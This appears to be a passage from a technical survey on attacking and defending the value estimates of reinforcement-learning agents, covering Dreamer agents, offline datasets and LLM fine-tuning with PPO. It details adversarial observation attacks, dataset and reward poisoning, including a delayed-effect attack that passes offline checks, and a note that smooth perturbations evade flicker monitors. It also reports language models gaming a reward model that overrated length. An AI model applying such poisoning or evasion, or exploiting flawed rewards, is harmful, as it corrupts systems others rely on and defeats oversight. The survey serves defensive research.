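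An attacker can choose when to intervene without using a critic. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) presents an attack that bases this choice on how strongly the agent prefers one action over the others. In five Atari games, it reduced the agents' rewards as much as a constant attack did, with a quarter of the interventions.

The reward attacks triggered by a high predicted value use similar timing, but during training. Their false rewards are then used to update the learner's critic, whereas Kos and Song attacked an agent that had stopped learning.

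### Whether the agent acts on its values

One way to distinguish the two kinds of attack is to imagine replacing every number a trained agent's critic produces with an arbitrary one, while leaving its observations alone. A deep Q-network agent would act differently, because it uses those values to choose its actions. An agent with a separate actor, such as one trained with PPO, DDPG, TD3 or soft actor-critic, would act differently only if it were still learning.

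An observation attack on a deep Q-network changes the predicted values used to choose the action, but leaves the stored network intact. Zhang, Chen and colleagues altered the pixels seen by a trained agent in Pong by at most one brightness level in 255, and its score fell from 21 to −21, the worst possible. Because its weights had not changed, the agent would have played normally again on clean images. By contrast, an infinite value in the traffic controller's table kept causing harm after the hardware fault had ended.

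### Agents that learn a world model

Dreamer-family agents look like an intermediate case. They combine each new image with a memory of earlier ones into an internal summary, the latent state, which both the actor and the critic take as input. During training, the agent simulates sequences of moves, and the actor learns from the critic's predictions for them.

The value suppression attack in *ARB4WM* alters the image to make the critic's prediction as low as possible. The benchmark attacks only trained agents whose parameters are frozen, so they don't learn from imagined sequences. The actor chooses every action, and the low prediction can't influence it, although the attack's stated rationale assumes that the prediction will change the agent's behaviour.

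The attack works because the altered image also changes the latent state from which the actor chooses its actions. Deleting the critic after the attacker had computed the altered images would not change those actions. By the test above, this is an observation attack, although its objective is a predicted value.

It does about as much damage as attacks on the policy. The benchmark averages performance over a range of alteration sizes, with 1 as the best possible score. The table gives the averages for two of the four agents, over ten robot-arm tasks and ten other control tasks.

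| What the attack targets | R2-Dreamer, arm | Dreamer-InfoNCE, arm | R2-Dreamer, control | Dreamer-InfoNCE, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 0.873 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.763 |
| Predicted value | 0.497 | 0.427 | 0.350 | 0.313 |
| Policy: move it away from its normal actions | 0.587 | 0.519 | 0.351 | 0.319 |
| Policy: make its actions more random | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.381 | 0.304 |

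Value suppression was the most damaging attack in 32 of 80 combinations of agent and task, and making the actions more random was in 28. The averages are close, so these counts may exaggerate the difference.

Minimising V(ŝ) barely affected PPO in Walker but succeeded against Dreamer. This may be because Dreamer's actor and critic share the latent state, so a change that disturbs one is likely to disturb the other. If the actor and critic are separate networks, a change can lower the critic's prediction without affecting the actor.

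Because these agents have a memory, an attack can affect them after it stops. On four control tasks, R2-Dreamer scored 0.678 when value suppression covered the first half of each episode and 0.737 when it covered the second half. *ARB4WM* attributes the lower score to false information that remains in memory. An early attack may also leave the robot in a bad position, which lowers the reward even if its memory is accurate. In either case, the damage ends with the episode because the agent starts the next one with a fresh memory.

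### An attack built from the critic's gradients

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, also lower the predicted value of a frozen Dreamer agent, but they coordinate the alterations from frame to frame. The attacker does the following:

1. It takes 600 frames from an unattacked run and computes, for each one, the pixel changes that most reduce the critic's prediction.
2. It extracts the 32 patterns that best summarise these changes.
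3. During the attack, it adjusts only the strengths of those 32 patterns, instead of 12,288 separate pixel values.
4. It mixes the new strengths with the previous frame's, giving the previous ones a weight of 75%, so the alteration changes smoothly.

The table compares CIVA with four attacks on the policy. All could change each pixel by up to 24 out of 255 brightness levels, and all began at step 200 of episodes that lasted up to 1,000 steps.

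| Attack | Walker | Pong | Crafter (a survival game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | 21 | 10.1 |
| Largest change in action probabilities (MAD) | 935 | 7 | 8.1 |
| Learned attacker (PA-AD) | 787 | 17 | 8.1 |
| Distance between action distributions (DAPGD) | 773 | 19 | 9.1 |
| One fixed pattern for all frames (UAP-RL) | 731 | 18 | 7.1 |
| CIVA | 704 | 3 | 7.1 |

CIVA did the most damage in two tasks and tied for the most in the third. Wang and colleagues describe the Pong result as a drop of 86%, but scores can go as low as −21, so the agent's score fell by 18 of a possible 42 points, and it still won. Each figure is an average over only five episodes. Every average for Pong is a whole number, which suggests that the five games hardly varied.

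Consistency over time may explain much of CIVA's advantage, so the results don't show that values are a better target than the policy. When the researchers removed the shared patterns and the smoothing, and used the critic to alter each frame separately, the loss in Walker fell from 26% to 13%. Three of the four policy attacks caused losses larger than 13%. The fixed pattern, which was designed to change the policy, caused a loss of 23%.

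The choice of target did matter in another comparison, where patterns built from the agent's prediction of its next reward, instead of its long-term value, reduced the return by only 5%. Building patterns from a policy attack would show more directly what the critic contributes, but Wang and colleagues didn't try this.

### The two kinds of attack compared

| | Observation attack on a trained agent | Value-manipulation attack |
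|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | The agent's input, while the true state and stored values stay intact | Stored values, messages between critics, or the data and rewards they learn from |
| How the attacker may use a critic | To find harmful inputs or time the attack | As the target, sometimes with a second, accurate critic as a guide |
| Access | The sensors or their link to the agent, and usually the policy's weights for the strongest attacks | The device, the learning network, the reward channel or the training data |
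| Timing | While the trained agent is acting | Before or during learning |
| Damage after the attack stops | Normally ends at once, or with the episode if the agent has a memory | Lasts until further learning corrects the values, and can be permanent |
| Visible signs | Unusual inputs, and returns that recover on clean inputs | Poor behaviour on clean inputs, sometimes with normal TD errors |
| Suitable defences | Input filters and policies that small changes don't affect | Redundant copies, robust averages, reward limits and checks on training data |

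Altering observations during training is both an observation attack and an attack on learning, because the false inputs become training data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues provide evidence of this for PPO. They trained agents under an observation attack, hoping to make them resistant. On clean observations, the Hopper agents then earned only 174 if the attack had covered half of training and 6 if it had covered all of it, compared with 3,168 after normal training. The damage outlasted the attack, but the experiment doesn't show whether the critic, the actor or both had learned the wrong thing.

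Monitoring for alterations that flicker from one frame to the next may not reliably detect every attack. In Walker, the three policy attacks that compute a new alteration for each frame changed it by an average of 9 to 20 brightness levels per pixel between frames. CIVA changed its alteration by about 0.6, so a flicker detector would be much less likely to detect it.

Input filters also have mixed results. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic agents in 192 combinations of attack and defence. Some defences lowered performance more than the attacks they were meant to stop. Averaging the last three observations did consistently well.

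*ARB4WM* measures recovery with the same formula as the recovered share. Image compression and median filtering restored part of the lost return, but less when the attacker accounted for the filter. Added noise sometimes made returns worse. None of these filters would correct a false reward or a corrupted table.

### Training a policy to ignore small changes

Instead of filtering the inputs, a developer can train the policy to respond in nearly the same way to all permitted versions of an observation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues base this approach on a bound. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any permitted ŝ. This distance is the most by which the probability of any set of actions can differ. The strongest observation attack then lowers the value of any state by at most

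2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D,

where R is the size of the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the factor in front of D is 19,802. Values in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so the bound says something useful only if D is below about 0.01. It gives a reason to make D small, but hardly a practical guarantee.

The state-adversarial regulariser turns this into a penalty during training. A PPO policy for a robot usually draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and variance σ². For each state in the batch, the learner finds the permitted ŝ that changes the mean most and adds a penalty proportional to

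(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))²/(2σ²),

summed over the parts of the action. If an alteration moves a motor command from 0.5 to 0.8 and σ is 0.3, this comes to 0.5. To find the worst ŝ, the learner either runs a noisy gradient search or uses convex relaxation, a method that computes a guaranteed upper limit on the change.

The next table gives results for the version with the gradient search. "Under attack" is the lowest average return across five attacks, including Robust Sarsa. The recovered share is calculated from these returns.

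| Task | PPO, no attack | PPO, under attack | Regularised PPO, no attack | Regularised PPO, under attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 | 0.28 |
| Walker | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 | 1.18 |

The share for Humanoid exceeds 1 because the regularised agent learned the task better than ordinary PPO, even without an attack. In Hopper, the defence recovered little more than a quarter of the lost score. For DQN, the regulariser keeps the same action highest-valued across all permitted observations. It restored the Pong score from −21 to 21, a recovered share of 1.

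Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, point out that this regulariser treats each state separately and ignores how errors build up over an episode. Their method, Advis, estimates the return under attack from episodes that the agent has already collected:

1. It uses convex relaxation to compute the range of mean actions an attacker could cause in each state.
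2. Within that range, it assumes the worst. Actions with a positive advantage become as unlikely as possible, and the others become as likely as possible.
3. It reweights the collected episodes by how probable their actions would be under this worst-case policy.
4. It adds a term to the training loss that favours a high estimated return under attack, or a small gap between that return and the normal one.

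The weights multiply from step to step, which makes long episodes difficult. If the worst-case policy gives every action 95% of its normal probability, a 100-step episode has a weight of only 0.006. Advis therefore uses shorter stretches of experience and gradually increases the assumed attack size during training.

Andam and colleagues report better worst-case performance than earlier methods on simulated robots. They tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers rather than the usual 30 to 200. The training settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent often produced weak ones against another. Tests with only a few attacks, including those in the last table, may therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

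### Why smoothness doesn't correct false values

A smooth policy gives similar responses to similar observations, but those responses can all be wrong. In the two-step example, an attacker who replaces the reward of 10 in state B with 2 teaches a PPO agent to prefer short in state A. If the agent also chooses short with the same probability for every observation close to A, the smoothness penalty is zero. The regulariser contains no reward, advantage or learning target, so it can't penalise the mistake.

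The bound on the agent's loss has the same limitation. It compares a policy's return under attack with its return on clean observations, so a policy that ignores its observations has no loss under an observation attack, even if its return is low.

For DQN, the regulariser trains the network to give the action that currently has the highest predicted value the highest value at all nearby observations too. If false rewards have made a bad action rank highest, the regulariser could reinforce that choice. This might slow recovery after the attack stops, although the effect could be small because the regulariser requires only a small lead over the other actions.

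Smoothness is more relevant when the attacker alters observations during training, because the learning target then uses the value of a false next state. But the actions can stay in the same order while their values change. If two actions are worth 10 and 8 in the true next state, and the network gives them values of 5 and 3 in the altered one, the same action still ranks first by the same margin. The regulariser therefore doesn't penalise the change, but with γ = 0.99 the target is 4.95 too low.

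To prevent this, a developer would have to limit changes in the predicted values. The PPO version doesn't do that either, since it constrains only the actor's mean action, so the critic's predictions can still change sharply.

Advis depends on the critic more directly, because the sign of the advantage determines which actions it treats as good. If a false value makes going long look worse than average, Advis prepares the agent for an observation attacker that tries to make it go long more often, which is the wrong threat. No study appears to have trained an agent with either method while an attacker corrupted its rewards or critic, so the size of these effects is unknown.

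## Learning values from a corrupted dataset

Developers train agents offline, entirely from a file of recorded transitions, when trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as in driving or medicine. But an offline agent can't try an action it has underrated and correct its estimate, and every pass through the file trains it on the same errors.

Even with clean data, an offline Q-network's predictions for actions missing from the dataset are guesses, and the usual maximum over actions favours guesses that are too high. Some methods therefore lower the predicted values of unfamiliar actions, while others keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

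### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) takes the second approach. It trains three functions, none of which needs the value of an unrecorded action:

1. Q(s, a) learns by squared error from the target r + γV(s′).
2. V(s) learns from the Q-values of recorded actions. Its squared error has a weight of τ when Q is above V and 1 − τ when Q is below, so a τ above one half moves V towards the better actions.
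3. The policy imitates each recorded action with a weight of exp(β(Q − V)).

In the two-step example, suppose the file contains short (worth 4) and long (worth 9) equally often. With τ = 0.7, V(A) is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5. With β = 1, the policy imitates long with a weight of 4.5 and short with a weight of 0.03.

*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested several offline methods on recordings of three simulated robots, with random errors in 30% of transitions. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. EDAC and MSG, which use ensembles of critics to penalise unfamiliar actions, lost more than 60% of their scores on average, while IQL lost 31%. Behaviour cloning, which imitates every recorded action equally and learns no values, lost only 0.4%, but its average score under corruption was 23.7, compared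 with 43.6 for IQL.

IQL resists corrupted data mostly because its policy learns by imitation. When the researchers kept its value learning but let the policy seek the action with the highest predicted value, the score fell almost to zero, well below that of behaviour cloning. In ordinary IQL, false values only change how strongly the policy imitates actions in the dataset.

### What each false entry changes

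A recorded transition has four parts, and an error in each one affects value learning differently.

| False entry | Learning target | State and action that receive the target |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Wrong by the change in the reward | Correct |
| Next state ("dynamics") | Wrong by γ times the difference in predicted value | Correct |
| Action | Correct | An action the agent didn't take, which the policy then imitates |
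| State ("observation") | Correct | A state the agent wasn't in |

Errors in the last two rows can also reach other targets later, when the learner bootstraps from the values they have distorted.

Corrupted dynamics did by far the most damage to IQL. To find out why, Yang and colleagues collected 2,048 learning targets after training on the Hopper robot. False rewards barely changed the distribution of the targets, but false next states gave it heavy tails, meaning extreme values were much more common than in a normal distribution. They measured the heaviness of the tails with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 1% of its values are replaced with values 30 of the original standard deviations from the mean, half on each side, the kurtosis rises to about 81.

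The likely reason is that the random rewards were limited to between −30 and 30, while the predicted value of a false next state has no such limit. A false next state may combine joint angles and speeds that never occur together. V trains only on the states recorded at the start of each transition, so its prediction for the false state can be very wrong, and the dataset contains nothing to correct it.

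### Three repairs

Robust IQL (RIQL) makes three changes to IQL. The first is observation normalisation, which subtracts the mean from each sensor reading and divides by the standard deviation. Without this step, errors in readings with large values can dominate the input. Normalisation helped IQL in most of the tests on corrupted data, although earlier work had found little benefit on clean data. The mean and standard deviation come from the corrupted dataset, so a few very large false readings could distort both. The main tests didn't cover this case because they limited errors to one standard deviation.

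**The Huber loss.** The second change replaces the squared error in Q-learning. For an error x, the Huber loss is

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise.

Under squared loss, a target's pull on the prediction grows with the distance between them, whereas under the Huber loss it stops growing once that distance reaches δ. Suppose ten transitions have the same state and action, and nine have a target of 10, while a false next state gives the tenth a target of −90. The squared loss is lowest at the average, which is 0. With δ = 1, the Huber loss is lowest at about 9.89, where the combined pull of the nine good targets balances that of the outlier. If the false target were −9,990, the squared-loss prediction would fall to −990, but the Huber prediction would not change.

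The same property can hide a real but rare reward. If nine targets are 0 and one is truly 100, the correct value is 10, but the Huber loss gives 0.11. Yang and colleagues prove that Huber regression approaches the correct target as the dataset grows, even with heavy tails. Their proof assumes that δ is chosen suitably and that the errors average to zero, but an attacker has no reason to meet the second condition.

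The paper's advice on choosing δ is confusing. By the formula, a small δ makes the loss nearly proportional to the absolute error, so it should resist outliers best. The appendix describes the opposite effect and reports that δ = 0.1 performed most like ordinary IQL in tests with all four kinds of corruption, while δ = 1 was usually best.

**A low quantile over several critics.** Ordinary IQL uses the lower of two Q-networks' predictions. RIQL trains three or five networks and uses a low quantile, α, of their predictions. For example, five networks might predict 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10.1 and 10.2 for a clean transition, and 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 for a corrupted one, so that both sets average 10. With α = 0.25, the learner uses the second-lowest prediction, which is 9.9 for the clean transition and 7 for the corrupted one. If β = 1 and V is unchanged, lowering the Q-value from 10 to 7 reduces that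 action's weight in policy training by 95%.

Taking the minimum across the Q-networks would penalise the corrupted transition more than the quantile does, but under corrupted dynamics it lowered the values too much. Heavy-tailed targets make the networks disagree, which lowers the minimum, and bootstrapping carries the lower value into the next round of targets. In the Hopper test, this drove IQL's values steadily downwards. A version with a single Q-network did better under corrupted dynamics but worse under most other kinds of corruption. The quantile is a compromise between the minimum and a single network. Like TD3's minimum, it doesn't help when false data shifts every network's prediction equally.

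### Scores against ordinary IQL

The main tests used recordings made while a soft actor-critic agent was learning to control three robots, HalfCheetah, Walker and Hopper. Each test corrupted one kind of entry in 30% of transitions. In the random tests, false states and actions differed from the true ones by up to one standard deviation in each dimension. In the adversarial tests, a gradient search found the changes within the same limit that gave the lowest value estimates from a separately trained critic, and false rewards had their signs reversed. The table averages the published scores over the three robots. Each published score comes from four training runs, with the trained agents tested in an uncorrupted environment.

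| Corrupted entry | IQL, random | RIQL, random | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Dynamics | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
| Average | 43.6 | 60.0 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

About half of the overall gain comes from the dynamics tests. The paper's percentage losses imply that IQL scores a little over 60 on clean data, which gives RIQL a recovered share of roughly 0.8 in both the random and adversarial tests. But they also imply that RIQL scores about 72 on clean data, so part of the apparent recovery comes from RIQL being a better learner in general.

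RIQL also did better in AntMaze, a harder set of maze tasks with sparse rewards. With 20% of transitions corrupted, IQL averaged 19.4 and RIQL 34.5, while behaviour cloning and EDAC scored 0. RIQL takes only about 6% longer to train than IQL.

Yang and colleagues measured each repair's contribution on data with all four kinds of entry corrupted independently at a rate of 20%, which leaves about 41% of transitions entirely clean. Removing any repair lowered the score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most. In separate tests, normalisation helped against all four kinds of corruption. The Huber loss helped more with rewards and dynamics, which change the targets, while the quantile helped more with observations and actions. The paper presents these results only in bar charts, without exact values.

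### Limits of the 2023 results

Yang and colleagues chose α, δ and the number of networks separately for each robot and kind of corruption. A developer who doesn't know how someone altered the dataset can't do this, so RIQL with one fixed setting might score lower.

RIQL also has little protection against larger adversarial changes to actions. When the limit on the size of these changes doubled to two standard deviations, RIQL's score fell from 66.1 to 7.9 in Walker and from 63.6 to 23.8 in Hopper.

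The paper's theoretical guarantee is weak at these corruption levels. It bounds the return that IQL loses to corruption by

2R√(Mζ/N)/(1 − γ)²,

plus the ordinary errors of imitation. Here R is the largest reward, N the number of transitions, ζ the total amount of corruption, and M a measure of how well the data covers the policy's behaviour. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, the bound falls below the largest possible value only if the average corruption per transition is less than 0.000025. The proof also assumes that the learner has already found the optimal value function, so it doesn't cover the damage that false data does while the values are being learned.

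The benchmark also corrupts each next state independently of the state in the following transition, although the two should be identical. If the records are stored in order, a developer could find most false next states by comparing neighbouring records. Yang and colleagues defend the independent corruption by arguing that programs often load transitions as separate records, which errors or hackers can alter one at a time. They leave corruption of linked states to future work.

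### Later methods

Later papers store whole trajectories, so a false state corrupts both the observation in one transition and the next state in the transition before it. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) introduced the robust decision transformer (RDT) for such data. A decision transformer (DT) predicts the next action from a target return and the sequence of earlier states and actions. It has no critic and doesn't bootstrap, so one false record can't spread through learning targets.

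On the full recordings of the three robots, RDT averaged 53.3, DT 48.9 and RIQL 47.0. RIQL still beat RDT in two of the three groups of tests, but with corrupted states it scored 22.7 to RDT's 46.9. The paper didn't fully reproduce RIQL's published scores and suggests that RIQL may need longer training.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, repair the file before any learner uses it. They first tested what happens if a developer simply deletes every corrupted record. Even with perfect detection, the learners didn't fully recover, especially with small datasets, because the gaps broke up the sequences. ADG therefore uses two diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from data:

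1. The first trains on the whole file with extra noise added, which makes clean and corrupted records look alike and keeps the model from memorising the false ones.
2. It then estimates how much noise each record contains, and ADG flags the records above a threshold.
3. The second model trains on the unflagged records and rewrites the flagged ones, using the steps before and after them as context.

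The next table gives average scores before and after the repair, calculated from the published results for the same three robots. The corruption rate was again 30%, with changes of up to one standard deviation. "All" means states, actions and rewards.

| Corruption | IQL | RIQL | DT | RDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, states | 28.1 → 43.0 | 22.7 → 44.5 | 42.1 → 58.0 | 46.9 → 55.3 |
| Random, all | 20.8 → 31.5 | 18.8 → 33.9 | 44.0 → 49.9 | 45.3 → 48.5 |
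| Adversarial, states | 36.8 → 41.0 | 28.1 → 40.3 | 35.4 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 56.0 |
| Adversarial, all | 41.0 → 53.3 | 31.4 → 44.0 | 48.6 → 55.2 | 52.5 → 56.3 |

Without the repair, RIQL scored below ordinary IQL in every row, so its 2023 advantage didn't carry over to linked trajectories. This evidence isn't fully independent, because the averages for RIQL, DT and RDT under random state corruption match those in the RDT paper, which suggests that they come from the same runs. The same doubt about RIQL's training time would then apply. The highest scores all came from training a decision transformer, which has no critic to corrupt, on repaired data.

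ADG's detector is designed to detect noise, so it may miss false entries that resemble the data around them. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a stealthy attack that distributes one perturbation budget across the whole dataset instead of applying the same limit to every record. The paper reports that current offline algorithms remain fragile. A non-exhaustive search found no test of ADG against this attack.

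Other work improves the critic itself. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) trains RIQL's value network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. On HalfCheetah data with randomly corrupted observations, this raised RIQL's score from 26.0 to 33.7.

The search found no 2026 method with scores on these corrupted robot datasets. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) uses a different benchmark, OGBench, and replaces 20% to 40% of actions with random ones during data collection. Its method did best at every rate in a task with a robot arm and a cube. In a maze task, another method, ReBRAC, did better at lower rates, but *Drift Q-Learning* did better at 40%. If the simulator carried out the random actions, the recorded outcomes are genuine, and learning values from them is easier than learning from false records.

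### Poison that takes effect in later training

Many developers train an agent offline and then let it continue learning online. *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL* (Yu, Kang and Zhang, 2024) describes a dataset attack that harms the agent only during online learning. The details here come from a pre-publication version titled *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*.

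The victim first trains with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions missing from the data. The victim then continues with soft actor-critic, which has no such penalty. The attacker changes some recorded rewards so that offline training raises the Q-values of unfamiliar actions. The example below adapts a small demonstration by Yu and colleagues, with simpler numbers.

| Stage | Familiar action (truly worth 10) | Unfamiliar action (truly worth 2) | Choice |
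|---|---|---|---|
| Offline training on clean data | 10 | 1 | Familiar |
| Offline training on poisoned data | 20 | 11 | Familiar |
| After some online training | 10.5 | 11 | Unfamiliar |

The poison raises both values by 10, which doesn't change the agent's choice, so a developer who tests the agent at the end of offline training sees normal returns. Online, the agent keeps taking the familiar action, and the true rewards bring its value back towards 10. The unfamiliar action keeps its inflated value of 11 because the agent hasn't tried it. Once the familiar action's value drops below 11, the agent switches to the unfamiliar action, which is worse.

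An attacker can't set Q-values directly, so Yu and colleagues search for false rewards that produce the Q-values the attacker wants. The attacker trains its own CQL agent on the poisoned dataset, measures the Q-values it assigns to random actions, and adjusts the false rewards to raise them. The attacker's objective also includes CQL's penalty, which helps keep offline performance normal. The attacker needs the dataset but no access to the victim's networks.

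In the three robot tasks (Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah), the attacker changed 2% of rewards, by 4 on average and 5 at most. Genuine rewards in Hopper lie between 0 and 6. Offline returns stayed close to normal in all the tasks, but the average online return fell from about 3,000 to 2,600 in Hopper and from about 3,800 to 2,500 in Walker. It also fell in HalfCheetah. In Frozen Lake, where the attacker could change any reward, it fell from 0.65 to 0.3. Adding the same amount to every selected reward did almost no harm in the robot tasks, so the attack depends on which rewards it raises and by how much.

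The damage is temporary, because further online training corrects the overrated values, but even a temporary failure can be serious in a car or a hospital. Yu and colleagues test no defence, so there is no recovered share to report. A simple check would be to compare the critic's predictions with the returns measured at the end of offline training. In the example, a prediction of 20 and a return of 10 would reveal the attack. But an attacker could avoid this check by raising only the predicted value of the unfamiliar action, to just below 10. A small error online could then make the agent switch to that action.

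*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) builds on RIQL to protect both stages of training, but the corruption it describes is random, not designed to inflate values. A victim may also mistake the attack for an ordinary problem. Shin, Kim and colleagues note in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that even agents trained on clean data often do poorly online because their value estimates are inaccurate, and that starting from random values sometimes works better.

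## Unreliable value estimates in language-model training

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, and a bad critic can ruin that training without any attacker. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. It may come from a rule that checks the result of a maths problem, or from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score answers. After every token, PPO's critic, usually called the value model in this setting, predicts the final reward. The discount factor γ is normally 1, so discounting doesn't shrink an error as bootstrapping carries it back through the answer.

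### A critic that starts out wrong

Yuan and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5 32B on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). A rule gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and it solved fewer test problems. The rule checked only the final answer, so it was unlikely to favour short responses. Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to the critic.

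Developers commonly start the critic as a copy of a reward model, since both networks take text as input and output a number. But the reward model has been trained to score only finished answers, and it tends to score an unfinished one lower the more of it is missing. As a critic, it predicts values that rise as the answer gets longer, even if the new tokens don't improve the answer. Each rise produces a positive TD error, and GAE adds these errors up. Suppose the value rises by 0.01 per token and λ is 0.95. A token followed by 100 such rises gets an undeserved advantage of about 0.2, while a token followed by only one gets 0.01. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the learner comes to favour early tokens over late ones, which shortens the answers.

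The error formula for GAE suggests a more exact cause. Each answer is an episode, so a model learns to end its answers early when the critic's values are too low. Suppose ending and continuing are equally good, but the critic's values are 0.5 too low for all the unfinished answers that would follow. If the answer would run for another 100 tokens, continuing looks almost 0.5 worse than ending.

### A reward that fades on the way back

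GAE also multiplies the final reward by λ for every token it passes back through. With λ = 0.95, a token 100 places from the end receives 0.6% of the reward. Learners usually build the critic's target from the same sum, so for most of a long answer the target consists almost entirely of the critic's own predictions. Bootstrapping can still carry the reward back over repeated updates, but each update moves it only about 1/(1 − λ) = 20 tokens. An answer of 8,000 tokens would need hundreds of updates, while the policy keeps changing.

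Yuan and colleagues call their repaired version value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). It makes two changes:

1. Before PPO begins, the developer freezes the policy, lets it generate answers and trains the critic on the rewards they actually receive.
2. During PPO, the critic and the actor use different values of λ. The critic uses λ = 1, which makes its target the actual final reward. The actor keeps a lower λ, such as 0.95, to limit noise.

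After value pretraining, the answers no longer collapsed in length. After 100 steps of PPO, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic began to overfit after 100 steps of pretraining.

The AIME score also depended on the actor's λ. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, the score was 34.3% at an actor λ of 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Noisy targets seem to harm the critic less than noisy advantages harm the actor.

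*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines both repairs with five other changes to PPO. The table gives AIME scores with each repair removed. The columns come from different training set-ups, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Version | VC-PPO | VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Without value pretraining | Not listed | 11 |
| Without separate λ settings | 29.4 | 33 |
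| Complete method | 41.9 | 60 |

Removing value pretraining from VAPO brought back nearly all of the collapse, and removing the separate λ settings lowered the score by 27 points. The corresponding VC-PPO figure is harder to interpret because the version with an actor λ of 1 has the same score on AIME and on a science test. The ablation may therefore have set both λs to 1 instead of 0.95. If so, it measures the effect of a noisier actor rather than a fading reward.

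VAPO also adjusts the actor's λ to the length of the answer, l, using λ = 1 − 1/(0.05l). This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Removing the adjustment lowered the score by 15 points. With this rule, the final reward directly affects about the last twentieth of an answer, whatever its length. For the first tokens of a long answer, the actor still depends almost entirely on the critic, so the rule helps only if the critic is good.

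### Value models for noisy rewards

In those experiments the rewards were reliable and the problem was the critic, but the rewards are often wrong too. Byun and Perrault found a reward model that gave two empty summaries very different scores, one of them higher than the average score of a trained model's summaries.

A critic can reduce the effect of such errors. With λ below 1, a false reward affects most tokens only weakly, and the critic's predictions draw on what it has learned from many answers. In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) change the critic in two ways to try to reduce the effect further.

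The first change is an information bottleneck. The critic compresses the text into a short internal code with random noise added, and predicts the reward from that code. Its training loss is

(prediction error)² + β × (information kept about the text),

where β sets the price of keeping information. The critic should then keep details that help it predict rewards in general and drop those that only help it fit individual false rewards. The second change attaches a frozen layer from a language model, which turns the critic's internal features into predictions of the next token. An extra loss penalises uncertain or wrong predictions at the tokens where they are worst. This keeps the critic's features tied to the meaning of the text even when the rewards are misleading.

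The main test trained a telephone assistant with an unreliable reward model. GPT-4o scored the conversations on whether the assistant completed the task, dealt with the details of the request and spoke appropriately. The table gives the average of the three scores, which was 85.9 before training.

| Training step | GRPO | PPO | PPO, improved reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 85.5 | 88.1 |
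| 100 | 48.1 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 88.1 |
| 150 | 39.1 | 52.4 | 55.5 | 85.3 |
| End | 36.2 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 83.8 |

Models trained with PPO or with GRPO, which has no critic, learned to write longer and longer replies because the reward model overrated length. VRPO's replies stayed about the same length, but it still finished slightly below its starting point, so it may have slowed the damage without stopping it. PPO did just as well at step 50, and a developer with a trustworthy test could have stopped training there.

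In maths and science, the rewards were wrong because training treated the model's most common answer out of five as the correct answer to each question. Across seven tests, VRPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 34.6% to 38.1%, while PPO left it at 34.6%. In a maths experiment with Llama 3.1-8B, where only 42.33% of the training data was accurate, all the methods made the model worse. VRPO did the least harm, with an average accuracy of 24.9%, compared with 23.9% for GRPO and 22.8% for PPO.

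The two changes work better together than separately. The model trained on the questions from four maths tests, using majority-vote labels, and was scored on those same questions. Its average score was 37.4% before this training, 38.5% with the bottleneck alone, 39.3% with the language losses alone and 42.4% with both. Some of these tests are very small, however. AIME has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points to that test's score.

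### The minimum over several value heads

Like TD3, a value model can use the lowest of several predictions, each from a separate output layer, or head. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of PPO that does this. That version also uses the minimum as the value model's training target, so a low estimate carries over into later updates.

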